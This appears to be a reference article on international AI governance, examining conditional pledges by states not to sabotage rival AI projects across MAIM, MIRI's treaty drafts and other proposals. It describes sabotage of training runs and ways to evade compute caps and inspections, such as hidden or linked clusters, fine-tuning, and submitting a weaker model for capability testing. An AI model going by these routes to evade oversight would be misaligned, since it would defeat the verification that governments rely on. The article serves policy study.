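# Conditional Pledges Not to Sabotage a Rival's AI Projects While It Keeps to Development Limits

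## What a conditional pledge not to sabotage is

A conditional pledge not to sabotage is a promise by one state not to sabotage another state's artificial intelligence (AI) projects as long as the other state keeps to stated limits on developing AI. Sabotage here means deliberately disrupting or destroying an AI project by covert, cyber or military means, from secretly spoiling a computation to bombing the building where it runs. Spying and export controls do not count as sabotage, so a state could make the pledge and continue both. The state making the promise is the pledging state, and the other is the rival. In a mutual pledge, each state is both.

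Some strategists think that if one country looked likely to build AI far more capable than anyone else's, other states would threaten to sabotage the project, and might do it. The conditional pledge is a response to this worry. It sets terms for the threat by telling the rival how far it can develop AI and promising not to sabotage its projects while it stays within that limit.

### The five parts, with an example

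A conditional pledge not to sabotage has five parts: the act one side promises not to commit, the development limits its rival must keep to, the evidence that the rival is keeping to them, the judge who decides whether it has broken them, and the consequence if it has.

Suppose state A is worried about the largest AI developers in state B. A promises not to disrupt or destroy B's data centers, chip factories or training runs (the computations, often months long, that turn data into a working model). The exact scope of the promise matters, because if it leaves out the power stations that feed the data centers, A could cut the electricity and claim to have kept its word. In return, B agrees not to carry out any training run above 10^27 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total in a run is a common measure of its scale). B declares its large data centers and admits inspectors to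 provide evidence, while A continues to watch by satellite. A commission with members from both states judges compliance. If it finds a breach, A may disable the offending run after 30 days' notice, but must leave the rest of B's AI industry alone.

A year later, A's satellites detect a large site that B never declared. B says the site only answers customers' queries with an existing model and trains nothing. A asks for an inspection. If the inspectors find customer traffic and no training, B still has to explain why it didn't declare the site, but A's promise holds. If they find a training run at twice the limit, the commission can declare a breach, and A is again free to act against that run. If B refuses the inspection, what happens next depends on whether the two states agreed beforehand how to treat a refusal.

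Small changes to the terms would have changed B's position considerably. If A had kept the right to judge for itself whether B had complied, B's safety would have depended on how A's analysts interpreted a photograph. A single finding of a breach would have exposed every data center in the country to sabotage if the penalty had been the end of the whole promise.

### Why a state might attack, and what it could hit

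Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest published account of the motive in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that A has reason to fear B's project whether or not B can control the AI it builds. If B builds a vastly more capable AI and keeps control of it, B might gain weapons that cancel A's nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding A's submarines or shooting down its missiles. If B loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. So A could want the project stopped even if it didn't think B was especially hostile or careless.

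The potential speed of AI progress makes the fear worse. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, B would complete a decade of development in a year. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it explains why A might feel that it had to act early or lose the chance.

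A might not know when to act. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that nobody can yet describe the feared capability well or name reliable signs that a state is about to reach it. Building a capability also doesn't mean that an army can use it. These doubts weaken the case for sabotage, and they also make a conditional pledge harder to design, because its limits have to define in advance what A fears.

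Frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) depends on a modest number of very large, visible sites that a saboteur could target. The biggest data center listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at New Carlisle in the United States, has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, compared with the 800 or so that San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI, a research organization, finds such sites with satellite pictures, building permits and company announcements, and an intelligence service can presumably do better. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. Chip supply is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, controls roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate.

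Hendrycks and colleagues write that no current defense can shield an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. They add that building underground could take three to five times as long, and that hackers and disloyal insiders would still be a danger.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested part of this. In early March, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate military attack on private-sector data centers. Six months later, Amazon's cloud division could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region, and an insurance executive said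 in CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) that owners could do little to harden such buildings against bombs and drones.

But the attacks are poor evidence that a state would go to war over a training run. The targets were commercial cloud sites, and CNN reports that the motives were economic damage and Amazon's work for the US military. The aftermath also shows a limit to what sabotage achieves, since most of Amazon's customers in the Emirates were able to resume work in other regions from backups or copied data. An AI developer with spare chips elsewhere and a saved copy of its half-trained model might do the same, so A could start a war and delay the project by only a few weeks.

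### A threat joined to an assurance

Deterrence is usually described in terms of threats, but it also requires an assurance, a promise that a state will not come to harm if it does what the other side asks. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did much to found modern deterrence theory, argued in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes "if you stop I won't." A gunman who means to fire in any case gives the other person no reason to stop.

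A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Let *p* be the chance that A attacks B even though B complies, and *q* the chance that A attacks if B breaks the limits. Let *L* be B's loss from an attack and *G* its gain from going over the limits. Leaving everything else aside, B expects to lose *pL* by complying, and to come out with *G* − *qL* by breaking the limits, so it does better to comply when

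(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *G*.

B's incentive to comply depends on the gap between its chance of being attacked if it violates the limits and its chance if it complies. In an invented example, A attacks violators 70% of the time and compliers 60% of the time. B then does better by complying only if its loss from an attack would be more than ten times what it would gain by cheating. If A attacks compliers only 10% of the time, the loss needs to be only about 1.7 times the gain, even though the threat to violators is the same. If the two chances are equal, no loss is large enough, because B runs the same risk whatever it does.

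Schelling also warned that an enemy who expects to be attacked even if it complies has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it faster. For B, that would mean rushing the training run, hiding it, or spreading it across many sites, which are the things A least wants.

Some assurances are also easier to believe than others. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which is meant to keep an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which is meant to make the opponent stop or undo something. When A asks B only to stay below a line that B has not crossed, each month without sabotage is further evidence of A's good faith. But if B has to give up something it already has, it must wonder whether A will then demand more. A pledge with limits set above B's current projects therefore seems easier to believe than one that requires B to shut projects down, though it would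 do less for A if those projects were already what A feared.

Lonergan adds a complication that Schelling did not have to consider. If A hands its cyber operations to AI systems that act very fast, or that it cannot easily call back, B may doubt that A could refrain from sabotage even if it wanted to.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger the attacker expects later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to one the attacker thinks is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues give two cases of preventive thinking from the early nuclear age: the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program.

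The standard example of pre-emption is two gunslingers who may shoot even if neither wants a fight. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of an earlier book by Schelling, explains that each will probably die if the other shoots first, so each has to shoot if he suspects that the other is about to, or that the other suspects the same of him.

Sabotage of a training run is mostly preventive rather than preemptive, because the harm would come from what B might do with the finished model. The distinction blurs toward the end of a run if A believes that the model would give B a decisive advantage within weeks. The literature also uses the terms loosely. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preventive sabotage" in one place and "preemptive attack" on an AI facility in another. The distinction still matters for the pledge. Limits reduce A's preventive motive by holding back the development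 that A fears. The assurance matters more for B, which might otherwise conclude that A was days away from attacking its data centers and strike A's forces first.

### Three other things A could offer

A could promise never to sabotage B's projects, whatever B does. B could reasonably question whether A would keep this unconditional pledge if B came close to developing something A considered a threat to its existence. The pledge would be least believable then, when B would most need it. A would also give up its leverage over B's program and get nothing in return.

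At the other extreme, A could make a bare threat to stop B if B goes too far. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, starts close to this. They say a state can expect an attack if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. B then has to guess what counts as too far, and its safety depends on the judgment of its most nervous rival. Hendrycks and colleagues soften the threat by urging states to spare ordinary AI services and allow inspections, which is a step toward an assurance.

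*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that considers a "Threat of Sabotage" regime among other possible futures, argues that such a threat needs red lines that are clear, openly communicated and possible to monitor. It adds that security at the leading AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and thieves, yet poor enough for rival governments to see in and do damage. If a conditional pledge includes inspections, A no longer depends on weak security at B's projects to see what B is doing, but A would still need that weakness, or missiles, to carry out the threat.

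The remaining possibility is an agreement on limits with no promise about attack. It looks the most like ordinary arms control, but it may be the worst deal for B. B slows its own program and shows inspectors where its chips are, while A stays free to attack B's project even if B fully complies.

A conditional pledge removes that uncertainty but creates others. B now has to ask whether A will read ambiguous evidence fairly, whether a false alarm (a finding of breach when B has complied) could trigger an attack, and whether A will demand tighter limits once B has grown used to the first ones. These questions are narrower than whether A means to attack regardless, and the two states can at least partly answer them in the pledge's terms. B's doubt about whether A will keep its word is harder to resolve that way.

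### Whether any government has made one

A search of the news to early December 2026 found no government that has made such a pledge. The written versions come from researchers.

The official steps closest to such a pledge are between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions attacks on AI projects. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Either government could one day use such channels to complain that the other had broken a pledge, but no such pledge exists yet.

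Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, not whether they may attack each other's AI projects.

Even the threat in this bargain is largely missing from US public policy. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap. It recommends a short public statement of how the country would respond to theft or sabotage of its AI systems, such as through economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, supported by a longer, mostly classified policy.

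## Proposals that contain the bargain

None of the main published proposals spells out all five parts of the bargain. Most describe at length when a state may attack a rival's AI projects but say little about when it must not, so readers have to infer the promise not to attack from the limits on the threat. One essay instead proposes the promise without requiring the rival to keep to any limits.

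### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. They argue that AI projects are so exposed that the leading AI powers already live under the threat of sabotage, whether or not anyone has announced a policy. Their recommendations aim to keep the situation from escalating into war.

One recommendation is an escalation ladder, a ranked list of hostile steps that states describe to each other in advance. It runs from spying and covert interference with training runs, through open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centers. A state that knows the ladder is less likely to mistake a sabotaged training run for the start of a general war.

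To spare ordinary AI services, as the paper also urges, states need to know which projects count as destabilizing. Critics complained that MAIM had no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the original paper had named one, automated AI research. They mean research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy, unlike today's research by people with AI help. They write that sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves.

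That could serve as the limit in a conditional pledge, but Hendrycks and Khoja don't want deterrence to depend on precise lines. American generals have hinted that the US could respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Although nobody knows exactly where that line lies, nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with similarly vague lines for AI and make them more precise through continuing talks. If the talks failed, B would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

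An ambiguous line may be good enough for a threat, but it is awkward for a promise, because B might learn where the line was only when A attacked. The comparison with the power grid also makes ambiguity look less harmful than it is. A state can stay clear of the American line by leaving the grid alone, but an AI developer in B moves closer to the line as part of its ordinary work, whenever it automates more of its research.

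MAIM has a second condition, which B could break without training anything. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If B ignored demands for openness and fortified its sites anyway, they would treat that as ample confirmation of hostile intent, after which other states could consider graver steps. So B has to hold back its research and also leave its data centers reasonably easy to attack.

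Any state that feels threatened decides for itself whether its rival has kept to the limits, and no commission or court has to agree first. Initially, its evidence comes from espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will later add agreed checks, such as technology that confirms where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

The promise to spare everything else is mostly implied. MAIM threatens only destabilizing projects, which suggests that a company answering customers' questions would not be a target. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe a later stage in which the threat of sabotage supports formal agreements by disabling "advances that violate agreements," and it would make little sense to disable advances that comply. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. MAIM could therefore develop into something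 close to a conditional pledge.

Two further ideas in *Superintelligence Strategy* fit that later stage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that several states jointly control off-switches for destabilizing projects, so that they could stop a project without bombing it. The paper also leaves room for supervised automated AI research at a later date. That would change what B is asked to do, since B could eventually cross today's red line and still be safe, provided that other states were watching and could stop the work.

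### The treaty drafts and Article XII

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organization that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its proposal starts from a cooperative agreement and treats attack as an exception. The idea predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," as quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*.

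In September 2025, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* put the idea into legal language. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offer the text as an illustration. Member states would renounce superintelligence, cap the size of training runs, gather their AI chips into declared and monitored sites, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. The caps are well below the largest runs companies have already completed, so the treaty would require states to give up work in progress. Schelling thought this kind of demand was harder to pair with a believable assurance.

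Article XII sets out the conditions under which a member may attack. It opens with the claim that the permitted operations, called Protective Actions, can count as self-defense.

A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state, or anyone else, is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be a member or an outsider. The draft does not define credible evidence. A definition earlier in the treaty widens the condition considerably, because unauthorized development above the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A company that exceeded the limits while building a translation tool would therefore be treated as if it were building a superintelligence.

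Obstructing inspectors fits the bargain less neatly. Article XII lists breaches of the rules on training, chips, chip factories, monitoring and research, but not breaches of Article X, which covers challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspected sites. If B turned inspectors away from the undeclared site in the earlier example, A could cite the refusal as evidence that B was hiding something, but the refusal alone would not generally be grounds for attack.

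Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Before using one, a state should try milder measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. This duty does not apply in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations." That exception could be large, because the drafters justify early action by how fast AI threats develop.

The action must also be necessary and proportionate. Permitted means include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or on facilities "directly enabling AI development." That phrase might cover a power station that feeds a data center, which raises the same question of scope as the earlier example. States must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," which leaves the attacker a good deal of discretion. The ban on other aims is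 much firmer. A state may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military goals.

The attacker must explain its attack publicly, at the start or as soon as security permits. Its statement must give the purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, name the conditions for stopping, and commit the attacker to stop once those conditions are met. This clause is hard to reconcile with secret sabotage, because a state that corrupts a training run over several months will want to say nothing until it has finished. The security exception seems to let it wait.

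The operation ends if the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, if B verifiably gives up or destroys the chips or other assets concerned, or if A decides that the threat has passed. This is the clearest assurance in the article, because the first two conditions let B end the attack regardless of what A thinks of its intentions. But it covers only stopping an attack that has already begun, and B would presumably prefer an assurance that A won't start one.

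Article XII also commits members, including the target, not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, answer it with reprisals or sanctions, or call it aggression. By signing, a member accepts in advance that others may bomb its data centers in some circumstances. This commitment does not bind states outside the treaty, and it protects only actions that meet the article's requirements. A government under attack is likely to insist that the attack does not meet them.

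The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterward, and a state needs no ruling from it before attacking. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond with the same measures it uses against other violations, including a call for sanctions.

No clause in this sequence says that a member which keeps the limits is safe from sabotage. Article X does contain an explicit promise of non-interference, but it covers members' national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that check compliance. Any assurance about AI projects has to come from the surrounding text. Members commit in Article I to settling disputes in a way that minimizes unnecessary Protective Actions, and a member can file a complaint if another misuses them. Article XV, on withdrawal, comes a little closer to a bargain. A state that wants to leave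 must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. According to the draft, this cooperation helps the other members avoid using Article XII. Even then, the departed state remains open to attack if credible evidence later points to work on superintelligence.

### What changed in the November version

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised agreement in November 2025. It keeps Article XII almost word for word but greatly changes the institutions around it. The September draft has a 15-member Council that decides most matters by majority. In the November version, according to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council starts with only the United States and China, which govern by consensus.

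Under the September rules, a majority of the Council could find that an American strike on a Chinese data center had been unnecessary. Under the November rules, Washington would apparently have to agree to a finding against itself, and China could equally block a finding that it had broken the limits. If a finding were blocked, each government would rely on its own reading of "credible evidence." To prepare them for that, the November agreement has each government run an independent verification effort with access to everything the joint technical body learns. The drafters hope that states will wait for a ruling before they act, but concede that no agreement can force them to.

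The commentary on the November text explains why the permission is written down. Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken, but the drafters think this one depends on the threat, so they want it to be clear. Stating it openly also lets them attach conditions against misuse. MIRI's description of the agreement's purpose brings it closer to a conditional pledge. MIRI says that states that understand the danger of superintelligence might attack one another's projects anyway, and that the agreement is meant to prevent this by giving them inspections, a dispute process and an orderly way out.

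That is a reasonable account of why a signatory would be attacked less often, but it is not a promise. If A signed the November agreement and then secretly sabotaged a lawful training run in B, B could make a good case that A had acted outside Article XII, but it could not point to a sentence in which A had promised to leave lawful training runs alone.

### Thresholds announced in advance

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on MAIM and is written mainly for France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its author wants these states to announce, well before a crisis, what would lead them to intervene against another country's AI program. One suggested trigger is AI systems doing a substantial share of AI research outside a cooperative framework. Others are harder to measure, such as too little openness about how a country uses its computing capacity or a lead that is becoming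 difficult to reverse.

The states would also publish the steps they might take, from market restrictions through cyberattacks and other sabotage to missile strikes on data centers. They would deliberately keep the thresholds somewhat vague so that they never had to attack merely to protect their credibility. The author prefers to call this a warning rather than a threat because it comes with an offer to cooperate.

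That offer requires more of B than a cap on training. B could keep its largest training runs below every proposed limit and still look too secretive or too far ahead. It becomes safe from sabotage by joining the cooperative framework, and a fairly explicit aim of the strategy is to push reluctant states into one.

Under the framework, a new international organization would gather most frontier computing into a small number of supervised sites, far from cities, and would adjust the permitted level of AI capability over time. If a member broke the rules, the organization would first restrict its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to computing capacity in general. Members could also jointly switch off a dangerous project. The author suggests, only as an illustration, that about 30% of them might be enough to do so.

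That voting rule gives members some of the protection a promise would, since one nervous rival could not trip the switch alone. But the strategy also leaves states free to strike the sites with missiles in extreme cases, without a vote. The author wants this as protection in case someone captures the organization, which is a real worry when one body controls most of the world's frontier computing. The missile option also leaves a member in good standing dependent on the judgment of whichever state has the missiles. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

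### A promise without the condition

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a paper for a center at the American research organization RAND, Michael Mazarr proposes a promise not to attack. He suggests that the United States and China could formally commit "not to preempt the other's AI progress." Washington could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its posture. Mazarr calls the idea a mirror image of MAIM.

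Mazarr's proposal includes no development limit, no judge and no consequence for a breach, so it is the unconditional pledge described earlier, made by both sides. The omission looks deliberate, because he says that "enforced limits" are a poor fit for the dangers he expects. He also concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He treats promises as a base for further confidence-building, and as one part of a strategy that also includes better intelligence on foreign AI programs, continued investment in AI, and resilience against attacks and accidents.

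Mazarr can do without conditions because he expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing before they give a country much power. If no single step lets B dominate A, A never has to attack and gives up little by promising not to. Mazarr accepts that this could change if "a single, profound threshold emerged." Hendrycks and Khoja believe automated AI research is such a threshold, and think it could take a state to superintelligence within months or years.

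The two sides disagree about a forecast as much as about strategy. If Mazarr is right, a conditional pledge adds inspections and disputes to a promise that states could make more easily without them. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, B would be unwise to rely on an unconditional promise. A government that doesn't know which forecast to trust has some reason to prefer a conditional pledge, if the condition can be checked.

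Mazarr's resilience program would make such checking harder. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening the parts of a country's AI industry so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would read much of this as a sign of hostile intent. It also conflicts with Mazarr's wish to know as much as possible about what China is building, since China could hide and disperse its sites too. But if an attack would fail, B could more easily accept A's promise not to attack, because B would not have to rely entirely on A's word.

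This strategy still relies on threats. Mazarr wants each side to keep a secure ability to retaliate, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War, so that neither expects to get away with an attack. A would therefore face punishment for attacking, whereas under MAIM, B would face punishment for its AI development.

### Placing the chips within the rival's reach

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer plan from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is based on almost the opposite view of resilience. Under the plan, which Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the United States and China would ban rapid bursts of AI progress driven by automated AI research and publish what happens in their research data centers. Both countries would keep building data centers, but they would put the new ones where the other could destroy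 them without a war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a second safeguard, in which American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A can keep an ordinary pledge not to sabotage by doing nothing, but here it would have to keep sending the messages. They would give B constant evidence that the promise still held, but B's chips would stop running if A's system failed or A stopped sending them.

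If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the computing capacity that the other had built since signing. Older chips in protected storage would survive, so the two countries would return roughly to where they had started. This is a far larger consequence than disabling one unlawful training run, and the plan's writers seem to have chosen it because they worry most about the whole deal collapsing. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by one of them, ranks this danger above secret projects. The destruction would cause enormous losses for both countries, and Forethought doubts that either would carry it out.

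The plan is much less definite about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, with plenty of detail on making chips visible and destructible but no actual decision procedures. This gap matters more than it would in a looser scheme, because a mistaken finding of breach could cause both countries to lose most of their computing capacity.

### The proposals side by side

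The table gives the terms as stated in Plan A and the four older or better-known proposals. It marks a promise as implied where the promise has to be inferred from limits on the threat.

| Proposal | Act renounced | Limit on the rival | Judge | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Sabotage of projects that are not destabilizing (implied) | No unsupervised automated AI research; no drastic hardening of sites | The state that feels threatened | Rising steps, from covert sabotage to missile strikes |
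| MIRI's agreement and the earlier treaty draft | Attacks that fall outside Article XII (implied) | No superintelligence; caps and controls on training, chips and research | The attacking state first, the Executive Council afterward | Sanctions first if time allows, then cyber or military action against AI assets |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | None outright | Joining the framework and keeping frontier work in supervised sites | Each state before the framework exists; votes inside it, with single states free to act in extreme cases | Loss of access to models and computing, shutdown, or missile strikes |
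| Mazarr | Pre-emptive attack on the other side's AI progress (explicit) | None | None | None for AI development; retaliation against an attacker |
| Plan A | Disabling or destroying the rival's new chips while the deal holds (implied) | No rapid progress through automated AI research; open research | Not settled | Destruction of the computing capacity both sides have built since the deal |

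## Limits the rival would have to keep

The proposals would limit four things: the computing B puts into a training run, the hardware it holds, what its models can do, and particular activities, such as letting AI systems carry out AI research. The choice of limit affects how easily B could get around it and how much warning time A has. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of a breach until a response can no longer stop the breach's effects. If it is short, both states are worse off, because A may feel it has to treat the first ambiguous sign as proof.

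### Training compute

MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the November agreement. The number of operations is easier to define and measure.

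The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. B must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and needs no permission for runs below 10^22. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. It covers every model that predates the agreement, including the 50 to 100 that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Without this cap, B could go on improving one of those models.

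These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set an outright ban, with caps ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, the figure in the earlier example of states A and B.

The two states can calculate whether B has crossed a compute cap once they agree on what to count. Developers can do much of the same work with less precise arithmetic that needs fewer computing resources, so the draft counts the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. These definitions matter more than they would in an ordinary regulation because A's permission to attack could depend on them.

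In the middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing. A could therefore block a run that was well under the cap, and B would be in breach if it went ahead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would protect B a little better, because it counts 30 days of silence from the treaty's agency as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline.

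B could break the cap of 10^24 operations in about seven hours with a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, but training runs use only part of that. At 40% utilization, each chip contributes about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 per second and reaches 10^24 in roughly 25,000 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters.

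| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (reporting begins) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (highest cap compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. The difference hardly matters for large clusters. If B expelled the inspectors from a 100,000-chip site in the morning, it could pass the cap by evening. The New Carlisle data center would have enough power for about a million H100-equivalents, assuming one kilowatt each as Koopmanschap and Barten do, and could pass the cap in 42 minutes.

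B could, however, cross the cap before it built anything dangerous. Suppose B needed 10^26 FLOP, an invented figure, to train a model that A would fear. The 100,000-chip site would take 29 days to train it, so A would have about four weeks to respond after B passed the cap. Nearly all of that warning would come from the gap between the cap and the compute needed for a dangerous model, and nobody knows how wide that gap is. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would give A ten months to notice the run, but B might have the model A fears before it reached the cap.

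B could also improve its models while staying under the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), fine-tuning, and giving a finished model more computing time for each answer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that would fall below even the agreement's separate cap on post-training.

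### Hardware holdings

MIRI's agreement also requires B to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters.

This kind of rule makes a breach easier to prove. If A finds an undeclared site with 5,000 chips, it doesn't have to show that anyone trained a model there. In the earlier example, B's hidden site would have broken such a rule even if B used it only to answer customers' questions. But B could also be in breach because of a harmless site or a clerical mistake.

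The 16-chip limit fits the training cap because a cluster that small would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To make a forbidden run practical, B would have to gather many more chips. Buying, housing and powering them could give A signs of a breach months before training began.

But the agreement also lets B keep its large declared clusters in service, so people can keep using existing AI models. The seven-hour calculation still applies to those clusters, because B already has the chips and only has to stop cooperating. Scher and colleagues concede that this could leave other states little time to react. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They judged that the benefits of keeping the chips outweighed the longer warning that decommissioning would give.

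A duty to declare hardware therefore helps A know where to look but gives it little extra time against B's known sites. To gain time, A needs a limit on how much hardware B holds. The agreement's Executive Council may set a mild limit by capping annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. A stricter pledge could cap the size of each site. If B could have no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents in one place, it would need a month to reach 10^24 there, or would have to build a larger site first. This cap would give A extra weeks, but B would have to give up a good deal of ordinary commercial computing.

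The obvious way for B to evade a hardware limit is to hide the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Yet 1,000 chips are enough to break MIRI's cap in a month. B could also link smaller clusters together. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a developer could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years using linked clusters that each stay below the declaration line, and proposes limiting memory as well as speed. The agreement already treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so B would still be in breach, but A might never find out.

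### Model capabilities

A limit on what B's models can do would match A's fears most closely. *Superintelligence Strategy* names three capabilities of concern: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. B would cross such a limit when one of its models passed an agreed test.

MIRI doubts that such limits can work. AI systems improve gradually, so B could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. An AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so a company that set out only to make its AI better at programming would probably make it better at AI research too, and might exceed the limit by accident.

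Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. This is a problem for any deterrent, but I think it is worse for a pledge, because B has to stay below a capability limit and may only be able to tell whether a model exceeds it after training the model.

A model can also improve after it passes the test. MIRI points out that further training and better supporting software can extend its abilities in ways its developers did not foresee. B could exploit this by submitting a weaker version for testing and strengthening it later. A foreign government would know even less than the developers about what the model might become able to do.

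Testing also gives late warning, because B has to build the model first. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. The largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Once B had a dangerous model, A could destroy the data center that produced it and still not know whether a copy had survived. A capability limit would therefore have to be set well below the dangerous level. MIRI's agreement uses tests in roughly this way to supplement the compute cap. Its technical body can pause a permitted run if monitoring finds worrying abilities.

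Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be imprecise. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape a rival's expectations, but they point out that the law often constrains people with words like "reasonable". Tax law tries to avoid such words, and they consider it unusually fragile. They add that if automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones.

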